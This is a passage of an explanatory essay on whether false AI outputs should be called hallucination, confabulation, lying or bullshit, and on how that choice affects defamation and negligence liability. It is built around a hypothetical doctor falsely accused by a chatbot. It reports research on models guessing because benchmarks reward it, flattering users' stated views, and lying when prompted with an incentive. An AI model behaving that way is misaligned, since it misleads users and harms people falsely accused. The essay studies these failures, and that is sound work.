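# Hallucination, confabulation, lying or bullshit: how the words for false AI statements affect regulation and liability

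## False statements by AI systems, the four words for them, and the legal meaning of fault

Chatbots and other AI systems that write text sometimes produce false statements. A chatbot may give the wrong birthday for a scientist, cite a court decision that doesn't exist, or accuse someone of a crime they didn't commit. A neutral name for such a statement is *false output*. Engineers and journalists usually call it a hallucination. Some writers prefer confabulation, a word from psychiatry. Others describe the machine as lying, or as producing bullshit, a term that philosophers use in a technical sense.

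People argue over these words partly because of accuracy, since each word implies something different about what happens inside the AI system, and partly because of responsibility. A person can lose customers or a career because of a false output, and critics of the word "hallucination" think it helps the companies behind the system avoid responsibility for that harm.

### How a false output arises

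A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that estimates which token (a word or fragment of a word) is likely to come next. To make one, a developer feeds the program an enormous body of text and adjusts its internal numbers until it gives high probability to the token that actually follows at each point. *PretrainRL* (2026), a paper on reducing factual errors, gives the standard formula, in which training minimizes the average of −log P(next token | preceding tokens). This penalty is near zero when the model gave the real next token a high probability and grows as that probability shrinks. The formula doesn't measure truth, so if a myth appears often in the training text, learning to repeat it lowers the penalty.

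To generate text, the model computes probabilities for the next token, and the software picks one of the leading candidates, adds it to the text and repeats the cycle. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* explains that a setting called temperature controls how far the software may stray from the likeliest candidate to make the prose livelier. Developers also refine the model, partly by having people judge its answers. The model almost always gets grammar, tone and the layout of a news item right because these recur so often in the training text. Facts about a particular person recur far less often, so a well-formed sentence can still be false.

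Cleaner training text would not cure this. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compared the task of writing valid statements with the task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Any language model can do the sorting, after a fashion: count a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. For a model fresh from its first stage of training, on text without a single error, they proved that

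error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − (number of valid statements ÷ number of possible errors) − δ

Here δ measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated, and it is normally small at this stage. The fraction is also small when there are many ways to be wrong, as with a birthday, since one date is right and 364 are wrong. The remaining term, the sorting error, is large for facts that follow no pattern, because nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The team asked DeepSeek-V3, a freely available model, for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

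A doctor's disciplinary record is the same kind of fact. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no such errors, and Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because tests reward it.

Errors also compound, because the model continues genuine text during training but its own text in use. One wrong token early on can therefore set off a chain of others, which *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey of the field, describes as a snowball effect. For example, once a model has wrongly written "suspended" after a doctor's name, it is likely to add a date, a charge and the name of a regulator.

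Models have improved a great deal, but their factual recall is still far from complete. On AA-Omniscience, a test of recall and hallucination across several fields, the top accuracy listed in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* is 68 percent, for Claude Fable 5.1, a model from autumn 2026. A miss can be a wrong answer or a refusal to guess. There is also evidence that models hold usable signals of their own uncertainty. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites work in which larger models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in Scientific American that nothing in the process checks whether the text is true. It also affects the choice of word, because "lying" fits a system that holds some trace of the right answer better than one that holds none.

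### Four words and four relations to the truth

A person who hallucinates perceives something that is not there and reports it sincerely, because the fault is in the senses. *Just noise in the neurons* (Von Csefalvay, 2025) traces the word's use in computing to a 2000 paper on enlarging pictures of faces, where software had to add detail that the original image lacked. In work on language models, the word no longer refers to perception. Kalai and colleagues use it for plausible falsehoods and note that these differ fundamentally from the human experience. Another common definition covers any output not grounded in the training data or the prompt, which could include a guess that happens to be correct.

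A person who confabulates fills the gap left by a lost memory with a false one and does not know it, according to Undark's *ChatGPT Isn't Hallucinating, It's Bullshitting* (2023). *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) adds that people present these inventions with confidence. In AI, it applies the term only to errors that persist however the model is adjusted at the time of use. One cause is that the training data never contained the information. If the model has the information and still gets the answer wrong, the paper calls the error a "semantic illusion".

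A liar asserts something they believe to be false, normally to deceive. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) applies this definition to AI models using questions that a model can answer correctly. It counts how often the model answers falsely when its instructions give it a reason to, such as by casting it as a salesperson who must sell at any cost.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech indifferent to truth, and *Machine Bullshit* (2025) applies that definition to language models. Hallucination, confabulation and lying ordinarily refer to false output, but calling a chatbot's output bullshit describes its true answers too, a consequence that Scientific American explicitly accepts.

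Some writers would use none of these words. Pantsar and Fabry (2024) argue in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes* that chatbots do not hallucinate, confabulate or bullshit, even metaphorically. Von Csefalvay would simply call false AI statements "wrong".

### The doctor and the chatbot

Suppose one company develops a language model, and a second company, which runs a website for finding doctors, offers the model to the public as its assistant. A user asks about Dr. Maren Holt, and the assistant displays the false statement that the medical board suspended Dr. Holt for fraud. That user and others who ask the same question go to other practices, and Dr. Holt loses patients.

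Dr. Holt is invented, but a similar case is real. In late 2025 Ed Hope, a British doctor with nearly 500,000 YouTube followers, found that Google's AI summary stated that he had been suspended for selling sick notes. According to Search Engine Land's *Doctor*, Hope said he had never even been investigated. He plausibly guessed that the summary had connected the name of his channel, "Sick Notes", with a real sick-note scandal involving a different doctor.

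The four words give four accounts of Dr. Holt's case, and each prompts a different question.

| Word | The account | The question that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The chatbot hallucinated a suspension. | What went wrong in the system, and could anyone have prevented it? |
| Confabulation | The chatbot had no information about a suspension and made one up. | Who let it answer when it had nothing to go on? |
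| Lying | The chatbot lied about Dr. Holt. | Who knew the truth, and who wanted the user to believe otherwise? |
| Bullshit | The chatbot produced a sentence without regard to whether it was true. | Who put such a system in front of people looking for a doctor? |

The first question may end the search for someone to blame if the answer is treated as a diagnosis. Von Csefalvay points out that people excuse those whose illness caused their error, as criminal courts do with an insanity defense. But if the answer is treated like a malfunction in a car, people will look to the manufacturer. "Lying" is the most serious charge in the table and the hardest to assign to anyone. If the machine has no beliefs, the charge must be against a person who believed the statement was false, and in Dr. Holt's case there may be no such person. The questions about confabulation and bullshit lead to decisions that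 people at the two companies made before the user typed anything.

### What the law means by fault

None of those questions is a legal test. Dr. Holt's most obvious claim is for defamation, which covers false statements that damage a reputation (called libel when written). According to Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025), a claimant in the United States must prove that the defendant made a false statement of fact that was harmful to the claimant's reputation, that the statement reached a third party (known as publication), that the defendant was at fault, and that damage resulted.

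In libel law, a statement is published once it reaches one person other than the claimant, as the Digital Media Law Project explains. The statement about the suspension was therefore published when the first user read it. If Dr. Holt had been the only person to ask the chatbot, there would be no publication and therefore no libel, however outrageous the answer.

Negligence is the ordinary degree of fault. In English law, a person is negligent if they owe others a duty of care, fall short of the required standard and so cause foreseeable harm. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body, applied this test to AI in July 2026 in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. Courts have often cited the taskforce's statements of English law. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, the taskforce thinks that when a chatbot's false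 statement causes harm, courts should examine the careless acts that allowed the output, such as decisions in design, testing and deployment, rather than the output itself. In Dr. Holt's case, this means asking whether the developer tested for false accusations against named people, or whether the website's owner could have blocked answers about disciplinary matters.

Under strict liability, a defendant must pay for harm caused by its product or activity even if it was not careless. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the main English example, manufacturers' liability for defective products. This liability covers death, personal injury and damage to private property, and it currently applies to AI only inside physical goods such as robots. Dr. Holt's claim would fail on both counts, because the loss was of income and was caused by software.

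Actual malice, an American standard, is at the other end. Despite its name, it has nothing to do with spite. A public official or public figure who sues for libel must prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The US Supreme Court case *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974) shows how demanding this is. A magazine had falsely called Elmer Gertz, a Chicago lawyer, a "Communist-fronter" and implied that he had a criminal record. Its managing editor had checked nothing and knew nothing about Gertz beyond the article. This was not actual malice, because failing to investigate is not by itself reckless. To be reckless, the publisher must have been highly aware that the statement was probably false.

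Gertz still won his appeal because the justices held that he was a private individual. States may set a lower standard for private individuals, provided that they require some fault. Under that lower standard, a claimant who doesn't prove actual malice can recover only for actual injury, with no presumed or punitive damages. Dr. Holt, a respected professional without general fame, would probably count as private too, though a doctor with Hope's following would be harder to classify.

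Damages are money for harm already done. An injunction is a court's order to do something or to stop, for instance to stop displaying the sentence about the suspension. A claimant may be able to get an injunction without damages, because some legal systems grant injunctions without proof that anyone was careless. An injunction would not restore Dr. Holt's lost income. It would also be less certain to end the accusation than an injunction against a newspaper article, because a chatbot composes a new answer each time. When Search Engine Land repeated a search about Hope, the summary had changed into a muddled account of an online creator and a brand deal.

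### Who can be liable

An AI system is not a legal person. It owns nothing and cannot be sued, so liability has to fall on a human being or a firm. Employers are liable for wrongs that their staff commit, but a claimant cannot treat a chatbot as its owner's employee. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the taskforce reasoned that this kind of liability requires another legal person who did the wrong. Air Canada lost a case in which it argued that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity".

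The developer built the model and chose how to train it. In the summary *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, Whittaker, a member of the taskforce's expert group, reports that the maker of a general-purpose model is unlikely to be liable for uses it could not foresee, while the maker of a narrowly targeted application is more likely to be liable. The deployer, here the website for finding doctors, chose the setting and presented the assistant as its own. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, would hold the deployer responsible because a firm should stand by its software's statements as it must stand by its employees'. In many real cases, including Google's, one company is both developer and deployer.

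The user is a weaker candidate for liability. UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025) notes that someone who believes an AI system's false accusation and takes their business elsewhere is not liable for defamation. A user who posted the accusation on a neighborhood forum could be liable, because that would be a new publication.

If none of these parties is liable, Dr. Holt bears the loss. According to Enyo Law, this is the general rule in English law when harm occurs without fault and no contractual warranty covers it. Any account of who pays for false outputs therefore has to include the possibility that the victim is not compensated.

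### Two claims about the power of a word

People who care which word is used make two different claims, often together. The first is that the word affects who gets blamed. United Nations University's *Concern around saying AI hallucinates* holds that "hallucinates" "subtly shifts the blame to the non-sentient AI" and lets developers escape responsibility. Scientific American warns more generally that attributing agency to the programs may draw blame away from the people who make and use them. Researchers can test this psychological claim by giving people the same story in different words and asking whom they hold responsible.

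The second claim is that the choice of word changes what the law requires. On this view, a judge who writes "hallucination" applies a different test from one who writes "false statement", or a statute covers different companies depending on the term its drafters chose. The evidence for this claim is in rulings, statutes and regulators' texts.

Either claim could be true without the other. Newspaper readers might dismiss what happened to Dr. Holt as a computer's hallucination while a court orders the website's owner to pay, or they might be furious with the developer while the law gives Dr. Holt nothing. Public opinion could also affect liability in an American jury trial, where people who have read the headlines decide whether a company took reasonable care.

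## The case for calling it hallucination or confabulation

"Hallucination" and "confabulation" both describe a false output as an unintended error. Their supporters disagree mainly about which human condition the error resembles. Responsibility depends more on whether the error has a cause that a company controls. Research since 2025 suggests that it often does, so both words are weaker excuses than they sound.

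### How "hallucination" became the usual word

Engineers first used "hallucination" for something they wanted. In "Hallucinating Faces", the 2000 paper that von Csefalvay identified, Baker and Kanade had a program enlarge photographs by adding detail based on what it had learned, whereas standard software calculates each new pixel from its neighbors by a fixed formula. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, add that computer vision researchers regarded this kind of hallucination as an asset, and used the word for filling in missing parts of pictures and for generating new ones.

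The word came to mean an error in tasks where the output has to match a source. An image program hallucinated when it detected an object that was not in the picture. In 2017, researchers complained that neural translation systems often produced fluent sentences unrelated to the original text. In work on automatic summaries, a hallucination was content inconsistent with the source document. Researchers distinguished "intrinsic" hallucinations, which contradict the source, from "extrinsic" ones, which add claims that cannot be confirmed from it. In all these tasks, a checker can compare the output with the source. A chatbot answering from its training has no such source to compare with, so the word's meaning widened to include plausible but false statements about the world.

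The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 spread the word "hallucination" beyond computer science. Maleki and colleagues found hardly any definitions in other fields before that date. AuntMinnie's *Does ChatGPT really hallucinate?* repeats a claim that the chatbot sense came from Kevin Roose, a New York Times reporter who described an unsettling conversation with Bing's chatbot in February 2023. Roose can't have originated it, given the earlier research, but coverage of that kind probably brought it to general readers. Cambridge Dictionary then made "hallucinate" its word of the year for 2023, which *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* cites as a sign of its place in public debate. Dictionary.com reported a 46 percent rise in searches for it. According to Maleki and colleagues, press articles at the time mostly featured interviews with the heads of big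 technology companies about how they would prevent hallucinations. Many readers therefore encountered the word in the companies' own account of the problem.

The word "hallucination" is widely used but has no agreed meaning. Maleki and colleagues searched 14 databases for records from January 2013 to October 2023 and retrieved 3,753, of which 333 defined AI hallucination in connection with language models. They found no consistent definition, and some definitions contradicted each other. For *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Hazel Kim and colleagues examined 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35 percent defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 agreed that researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four said they had done so in their own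 work.

### What speaks for "hallucination"

The obvious argument for "hallucination" is that people already know the word, as even its opponents concede. A patient who hears that a chatbot hallucinates will understand that it can produce things that aren't there, whereas "confabulates" would need explaining.

The word "hallucination" also suits measurement, once a tester defines it. If a hallucination is a wrong answer to a question with a known answer, anyone can count hallucinations without first deciding what a model believes or whether it cares about the truth. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini, a later OpenAI model, often declined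 to answer and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy, which counts only right answers. Counting hallucinations reveals a difference that any company choosing between the two models for medical questions would want to know about.

Finally, people can say that a chatbot "hallucinated" without accusing anyone of deceit. In Dr. Holt's case, there is no sign that anyone at either company wanted users to believe the chatbot's accusation, so the facts don't support "lied". Someone who says the chatbot "hallucinated" can still hold that its developer was negligent.

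### Confabulation as the closer clinical analogy

An essay in the science magazine Undark was early to suggest "confabulation" as the alternative. Published in April 2023, it called the word the "more apt term" if writers wanted to stay with psychiatric language, although its own title used "bullshitting". *Hallucination or Confabulation?* (Smith, Greaves and Panch, 2023) made the fullest clinical argument that November. It argues that a language model has no sensory experience, so it cannot mistake a false experience for a real one. Instead, the model makes things up from patterns in its training text and the wording of the question, as patients with dementia or a brain injury may do when they reconstruct an event from general knowledge, expectations and context.

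Smith and colleagues admit that "confabulation" is less familiar and less evocative than "hallucination", but they prefer it because it doesn't imply consciousness. They answer the objection that any clinical term makes the machine sound human by arguing that a more accurate metaphor helps people understand the technology without crediting it with human traits. Confabulation often follows damage to the brain's right hemisphere, which leaves the left to produce confident, over-literal accounts with less to check them. Smith and colleagues compare a language model to the unchecked left hemisphere and a human reviewer to the missing right one. The comparison is loose as neuroscience, but it implies that a doctor's office or website that removes the reviewer loses its check on the model's false statements.

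Psychiatry researchers have since refined the argument. In *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) would keep both words for different systems. They argue that chatbots confabulate, while speech-recognition programs come closer to hallucinating because they receive a signal and report things that are not in it. Whisper, OpenAI's transcription program, sometimes inserts words that nobody spoke, and about 38 percent of these insertions contain explicitly harmful material such as violence or stereotypes. The insertions are more common when the recording is silent or the speech is unclear. Similarly, people who hear voices are more likely than others to perceive words in ambiguous sound.

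De Boer and colleagues insist that chatbots resemble confabulating patients only in behavior. The patient's memory and monitoring system have failed, whereas a chatbot has no personal past to misremember. They also don't count errors copied from training data as confabulation, because the model is then misinformed. If the model had repeated an accusation against Dr. Holt from a malicious web page, "confabulation" would be the wrong word.

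"Confabulation" has gained some support outside research journals. The radiology site AuntMinnie quoted a critic who wanted doctors to adopt the term, and the US standards agency NIST chose it for its guidance on generative AI. Researchers may prefer a plainer word. Kim and colleagues cite a survey in which about 40 percent of respondents favored "fabrication".

### The psychiatric objections and the replies

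Søren Østergaard and Kristoffer Nielbo of Aarhus University argued in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* in 2023 that the word "hallucination" is imprecise and may stigmatize, according to a summary by the Center for Humanities Computing, *New article in Schizophrenia Bulletin*. They consider it imprecise because a chatbot perceives nothing and its errors come from data and prompts. They would instead name the specific fault in the reasoning, such as a "hasty generalization" when a model makes a strong claim based on limited data.

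One defense, which Maleki and colleagues report from a well-known survey of the field, is that a hallucination is essentially an unreal perception that feels real, and fluent false text similarly seems real. This isn't very convincing, because the text seems real to the reader, who isn't the one said to be hallucinating. A better defense is that words change meaning when they become technical terms, and nobody reading the formulas of Kalai and colleagues would suppose that the model sees things. Von Csefalvay answers that the metaphor still influences people, because speaking of a defect in the machine's perception implies that it has perception. That objection is stronger for newspaper readers than for engineers, who have a definition in front of them.

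The stigma objection is that if "hallucination" becomes the everyday word for what untrustworthy machines do, some of the distrust may attach to people with schizophrenia. Hatem, Simmons and Thornton (2023), in *A Call to Address AI "Hallucinations"*, proposed "AI misinformation" for this reason. Emsley (2023), in *ChatGPT*, an editorial by the editor of the journal *Schizophrenia*, chose "fabrications and falsifications". But scientists use those two words for research misconduct, so they again suggest intent. Whether the everyday use of "hallucination" changes attitudes toward patients is an empirical question that editorials can't settle.

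Both objections also apply to "confabulation." Maleki and colleagues point out that it too names a symptom, and von Csefalvay considers it just as bad as "hallucination." Its narrower advantage is that it describes gap-filling, which resembles what the machine does, without implying perception.

Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University has a different objection, that "hallucination" makes a product defect sound like a mishap. He argues that the word suggests an uncontrollable glitch in an emerging mind, when the actual causes include incomplete training data and missing fact-checks. Von Csefalvay supports part of this on technical grounds. A model can produce a false output while working as built, with no bug, faulty hardware or mistake in the training run. That rules out the comparison with an illness and directs attention to the people who decided what to build.

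### A test for confabulation, and a word with two opposite meanings

Kim and colleagues keep "hallucination" as the general term but restrict it to confident wrong answers. They divide these into two kinds by asking the model the same question in different words.

For the test, the researchers take a question that the model has answered wrongly and ask it again in about ten paraphrases that add no hints, varying the instructions and the settings that control randomness. If any version produces the right answer, the model evidently had access to the fact, and the error counts as a semantic illusion. The name comes from a puzzle in psychology in which people who are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark answer "two", though they know it was Noah. If every version produces a confident wrong answer, the error is a confabulation. If no version produces the right answer but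 at least one produces an admission of uncertainty, Kim's team puts the result in a third category, expressed uncertainty.

An eleventh paraphrase might bring out the right answer and change a label from confabulation to illusion, but not the reverse, so the measured share of confabulations is a maximum.

The test put trivia questions to two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 62 percent of the errors were semantic illusions and 36 percent were confabulations. When an added instruction invited the models to say "I don't know" if uncertain, confabulations fell to 4 percent and expressed uncertainty rose from 2 percent to 32 percent. Most of the confabulations had seemed persistent but came from models that would say "I don't know" when given the option.

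The distinction also predicts what will repair an error. Seven methods that rely on estimates of the model's uncertainty corrected, on average, about 30 percent of semantic illusions and 4 percent of confabulations. Methods that supply outside information corrected about 20 percent of confabulations. For the website that accused Dr. Holt, rewording the assistant's instructions might be enough if some phrasings of the question produced the correct answer. If none did, the assistant would need access to the medical board's register or a rule against answering.

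Other researchers use "confabulation" for nearly the opposite. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) applies it to answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random number that starts the process. When asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, for example, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant and sometimes the wrong one. Under Kim's test this would be a semantic illusion, because the right answer does appear. Yarin Gal of Oxford co-wrote both papers. In April 2026, *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* still used the older 2024 definition. An expert witness who testifies that a chatbot "confabulated" could therefore mean that it gave the same wrong answer every time or that it gave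 a different one at each attempt. The difference could matter to a court asking whether ordinary testing would have caught the error.

### OpenAI's account: models guess because tests reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 paper by OpenAI and Georgia Tech researchers, explains why false outputs persist after the later stages of training, which should remove them. Kalai and colleagues compare the model to a student taking an exam that gives no marks for a blank, so the student guesses, and bluffs on written questions. People learn outside school that bluffing has bad consequences, but developers judge models mainly by exam-like tests. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks the team examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives some, though an answer containing a falsehood may still score higher.

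Suppose a model is 60 percent confident in an answer, and its answers at that confidence are right 60 percent of the time. Under ordinary grading, a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing has an expected score of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, and it would score higher on average than "I don't know" even at 1 percent confidence.

Kalai and colleagues propose that the question itself should state a confidence threshold, t. A right answer still earns 1 and "I don't know" still earns 0, but a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). At t = 0.75 the cost is 0.75/0.25 = 3, so guessing now has an expected score of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and the same model does better by admitting that it doesn't know. (The 2025 text misprints this penalty as 2; the version published in *Nature* in 2026 gives 3.) For a model with confidence p, the expected score of an answer is

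p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p exceeds t, so the rule rewards an answer only when the model's confidence is above the stated threshold.

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score of a guess at 60% confidence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.6 | Guess |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Guess |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | "I don't know" |
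| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | "I don't know" |

The *Nature* version adds an experiment on how a safety measure fares under ordinary grading. Kalai and colleagues had four leading models of late 2025 answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Judging from the scores, GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44 percent of all questions to 14 percent. Its accuracy also fell, from 49 percent to 42 percent, because some of the discarded answers had been right. The safer version therefore ranks lower on accuracy alone, but clearly higher when a point is deducted for each wrong answer.

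### Why this account weakens the excuse

The proof that even perfect training text leaves errors covers only the first stage of training. A company could cite it in its defence, but it does not establish that hallucination is unavoidable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it used a list of answered questions and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else. In a summary for OpenAI's website, they reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, on the ground that models can abstain.

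So a model will inevitably lack some information, but its developer can reduce how often it states guesses as fact. The developer decides which answers to reward in later training, which benchmarks to pursue and how many wrong answers to tolerate at release. No developer could have taught its model every doctor's disciplinary record, but it could have trained the model to decline to answer questions about records it hadn't learned. Whether it should have done so is the sort of design question that courts consider in negligence cases.

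The account doesn't prove that anyone was negligent. The 2026 paper calls hallucination an "unintended outcome" of training objectives and evaluation incentives, and a developer could argue in its defense that every competitor faced the same leaderboards. But blaming the whole field's grading habits is convenient for OpenAI, where three of the 2025 paper's four authors worked. OpenAI's own GPT-5-mini also weakens the defense. It often abstained, at a small loss of accuracy, which shows that a company could act before the benchmarks changed.

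### What later work has found

Later research also finds this incentive but traces it to more than one source. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds the stage at which people judge a model's answers. If they prefer confident, detailed replies, the model learns to give them whether or not it has the facts. This is also the developer's choice, and changing the public benchmarks would not undo it.

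The proposed remedy has had mixed results. In the *Nature* experiment, all four leading models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, each would have scored higher by never answering.

Smaller models barely respond to the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four openly available models. Telling the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 percent to 91 percent at t = 0.75. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but it lowered the rate by less than one percentage point. Moon then told the models how likely a given answer was to be correct, so they didn't have to estimate this themselves. They still largely failed to follow the threshold, so poor self-assessment can't be the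 whole explanation.

A deployer can therefore make such a model abstain much more often by adding one sentence to its instructions, but this method is crude. When Moon forced the models to answer, they were right on 35 to 61 percent of the questions, so a model that abstains on nine questions in ten is withholding many correct answers. Moon also tried using separate software that released an answer only if the model's estimated chance of being right exceeded the threshold t. This clearly beat the one-line instruction at t = 0.5, but at t = 0.75 it did worse when Moon tuned it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another. A filter that a company has tuned on general knowledge may therefore fail on questions about doctors, and the company would have to test it on those questions to find out.

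## The case for calling it lying

Unlike "hallucination" and "confabulation", which are words for mistakes, "lying" is an accusation. Most people who urged using it for chatbots in 2023 admitted that it was inaccurate, but wanted a warning the public would understand. Researchers have since defined it more strictly, so that a model lies if its statement contradicts the answer it gives to the same question in neutral circumstances. The accusation against Dr. Holt would not count as a lie under this definition, but some other false outputs do.

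### The dispute of April 2023

Within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, users were asking whether it lied. Davis (2023) raised the question in January in *Did ChatGPT Just Lie To Me?*, a post on the Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing. The argument about the word itself began on April 5, when the programmer Simon Willison posted on social media that "we accidentally invented computers that can lie to us" and can't make them stop. Several people objected to the word, and two days later Willison (2023) defended it in *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them*.

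Willison wanted new users to learn quickly that they couldn't trust ChatGPT on facts. Science fiction had taught people to expect an all-knowing computer that cannot lie, and ChatGPT seemed to be one until it failed at basic arithmetic or invented the contents of a web page from its address. But Willison used language models every day for programming and felt it would be unethical not to help others do the same.

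The main objections concerned intent and anthropomorphism, which Carl M. Johnson and Willison argued about on the social network Mastodon. Johnson held that lying implies an intent to deceive, and that this everyday meaning is too strong for any technical definition to override. He also thought the word encouraged people to see the machine as human when they needed to learn how strange it is. Another participant objected to Willison calling the falsehoods a bug. They argued that developers optimize the system for believability, so a falsehood that satisfies the user is a sign that the system is working as designed.

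Willison conceded most of this. He called the models "fancy matrix arithmetic" with no intent or opinions, and wished that ChatGPT didn't refer to itself as "I". He still defended the word "lie" because he thought that believing false statements did more direct harm than believing the machine was sentient, and that the second error could be corrected later. He contrasted "ChatGPT will lie to you" with a rambling paragraph that rejects "lies", "hallucinates" and "confabulates" in turn, and asked which message was more effective.

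Willison's short warning that chatbots lie is blunt, but it gives poor guidance on when to be careful. People who hear that a salesman lies look for what he stands to gain, and relax when nothing is at stake. But chatbots also get facts wrong when nobody gains from the error, such as a stranger's birthday. "It makes things up", a phrase Willison also used, is just as blunt and doesn't suggest a motive.

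Willison's original remark had a better basis than the example of the invented web page. He made it after reading a review by the researcher Sam Bowman, which describes models that agree with whatever views a user has stated, or that are more likely to endorse a common misconception when the user seems less educated. If a model gives one user the right answer and another the misconception, it evidently had the right answer available, so its false statement is much closer to lying than to filling a gap.

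### Blaming the system and its developers

Benj Edwards of Ars Technica warned in *Why AI chatbots are the ultimate BS machines* (2023) that companies might use "hallucinations" as an excuse to blame the model instead of taking responsibility for its outputs. He chose "confabulation" instead. The technologist Dan York replied that people should go back to saying "ChatGPT lies", because "lies" puts the responsibility on the system and its developers. York added that technologists who want the public to understand these systems must speak plainly. Paul Bausch quoted that passage on his blog and admitted that his own search for the perfect word sometimes worked against clarity.

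York's argument conflates ChatGPT with OpenAI, though their interests differ. "ChatGPT lies" makes ChatGPT the culprit, so a reader still has to infer that OpenAI is responsible, just as with "ChatGPT hallucinates".

York's aim can also conflict with Willison's. The better the public understands that a chatbot's statements are unreliable, the more easily its developer can argue that nobody should have believed what the chatbot said about Dr. Holt. This was already a practical concern. On the day of his post, Willison linked to Edwards's article and noted that recent defamation complaints against ChatGPT were drawing attention to the problem.

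The word soon became common in headlines. TechRadar's *Is ChatGPT lying to you?* complains that every few weeks a new headline implies that chatbots are "lying" or "scheming". The article quotes James Wilson, an AI ethicist, who rejects the idea that chatbots plot against people. He blames the companies more directly than York did, attributing the falsehoods to the "carelessness and negligence of the model providers", who trained their models on huge amounts of text without labeling what was true. His technical explanation is incomplete, because Kalai and colleagues proved that models can make errors even when their training text has none. Lawyers also use "lies" for effect. The activist Robby Starbuck's libel complaint over chatbot output refers to "radioactive lies", although a public figure must still prove actual malice.

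### A standard that needs no proof of intent

In *Truthful AI*, published eighteen months before Willison's post, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) tried to develop rules for AI lies. They expected future systems to choose whatever statements best served a goal such as making a sale. If truth was not one of the criteria, a single system could tell personalized falsehoods to millions of people without anyone intending to deceive them.

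Evans and colleagues therefore removed belief and intent from the definition. They call a false statement by an AI system a "lie" if it is strongly optimized to benefit the speaker, with little or no optimization for truth. Most false statements that GPT-3, a leading model at the time, produced by default would not count as lies, because they had not been optimized to affect anyone.

A regulator might still want to require honesty, so the team compared that requirement with truthfulness. For every statement S that a system makes:

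honest: the system states S ⇒ the system believes S

truthful: the system states S ⇒ S is true

An inspector can check a system's truthfulness by investigating the facts, but checking its honesty requires reading its beliefs, and a developer could prevent that by making the system too opaque. An honesty rule could also backfire, because if training rewards a certain falsehood but punishes dishonesty, a system can meet both demands by coming to believe the falsehood. One component may also have the correct information while the component that writes the answer has no belief that contradicts what it writes. Evans and colleagues compare this to a company whose spokesperson sincerely repeats something that other staff know is untrue.

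They proposed a standard against "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system could feasibly have recognized this. An assessor would consider what information the system had and what AI systems could do at the time, but not why the system made the statement.

In Dr. Holt's case, the assessor would first check the medical board's register and find that the accusation was almost certainly false. The assessor would then compare the assistant's answer with those of similar models that had the same information. If those models replied that they knew of no suspension, the assessor would classify the accusation as a negligent falsehood, without having to decide whether the assistant had lied.

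Evans and colleagues would then hold the developer responsible for failing to build a system that reliably aimed at the truth, or hold the "principal", the party directing the system, responsible for causing it to be untruthful. They would not sanction anyone if the system had good reason to trust an outside source that turned out to be wrong.

Negligence in the legal sense concerns the careless acts behind an output, but Evans and colleagues start with the output and ask whether a competent system would have avoided it. A claimant would find that much easier to show, because the evidence would not be held only in a company's records of its design decisions.

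The drawback is that some institution must decide what is true. Evans and colleagues worry that political interests could capture it and use it for censorship or propaganda. They would therefore concentrate on severe falsehoods and let systems make almost any claim if the systems express enough uncertainty. Allowing hedged claims works for disputed questions such as the effects of a minimum wage, but much less well for accusations against named people, because "Dr. Holt may have been suspended for fraud" would still drive away patients.

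### How researchers separate a lie from an error

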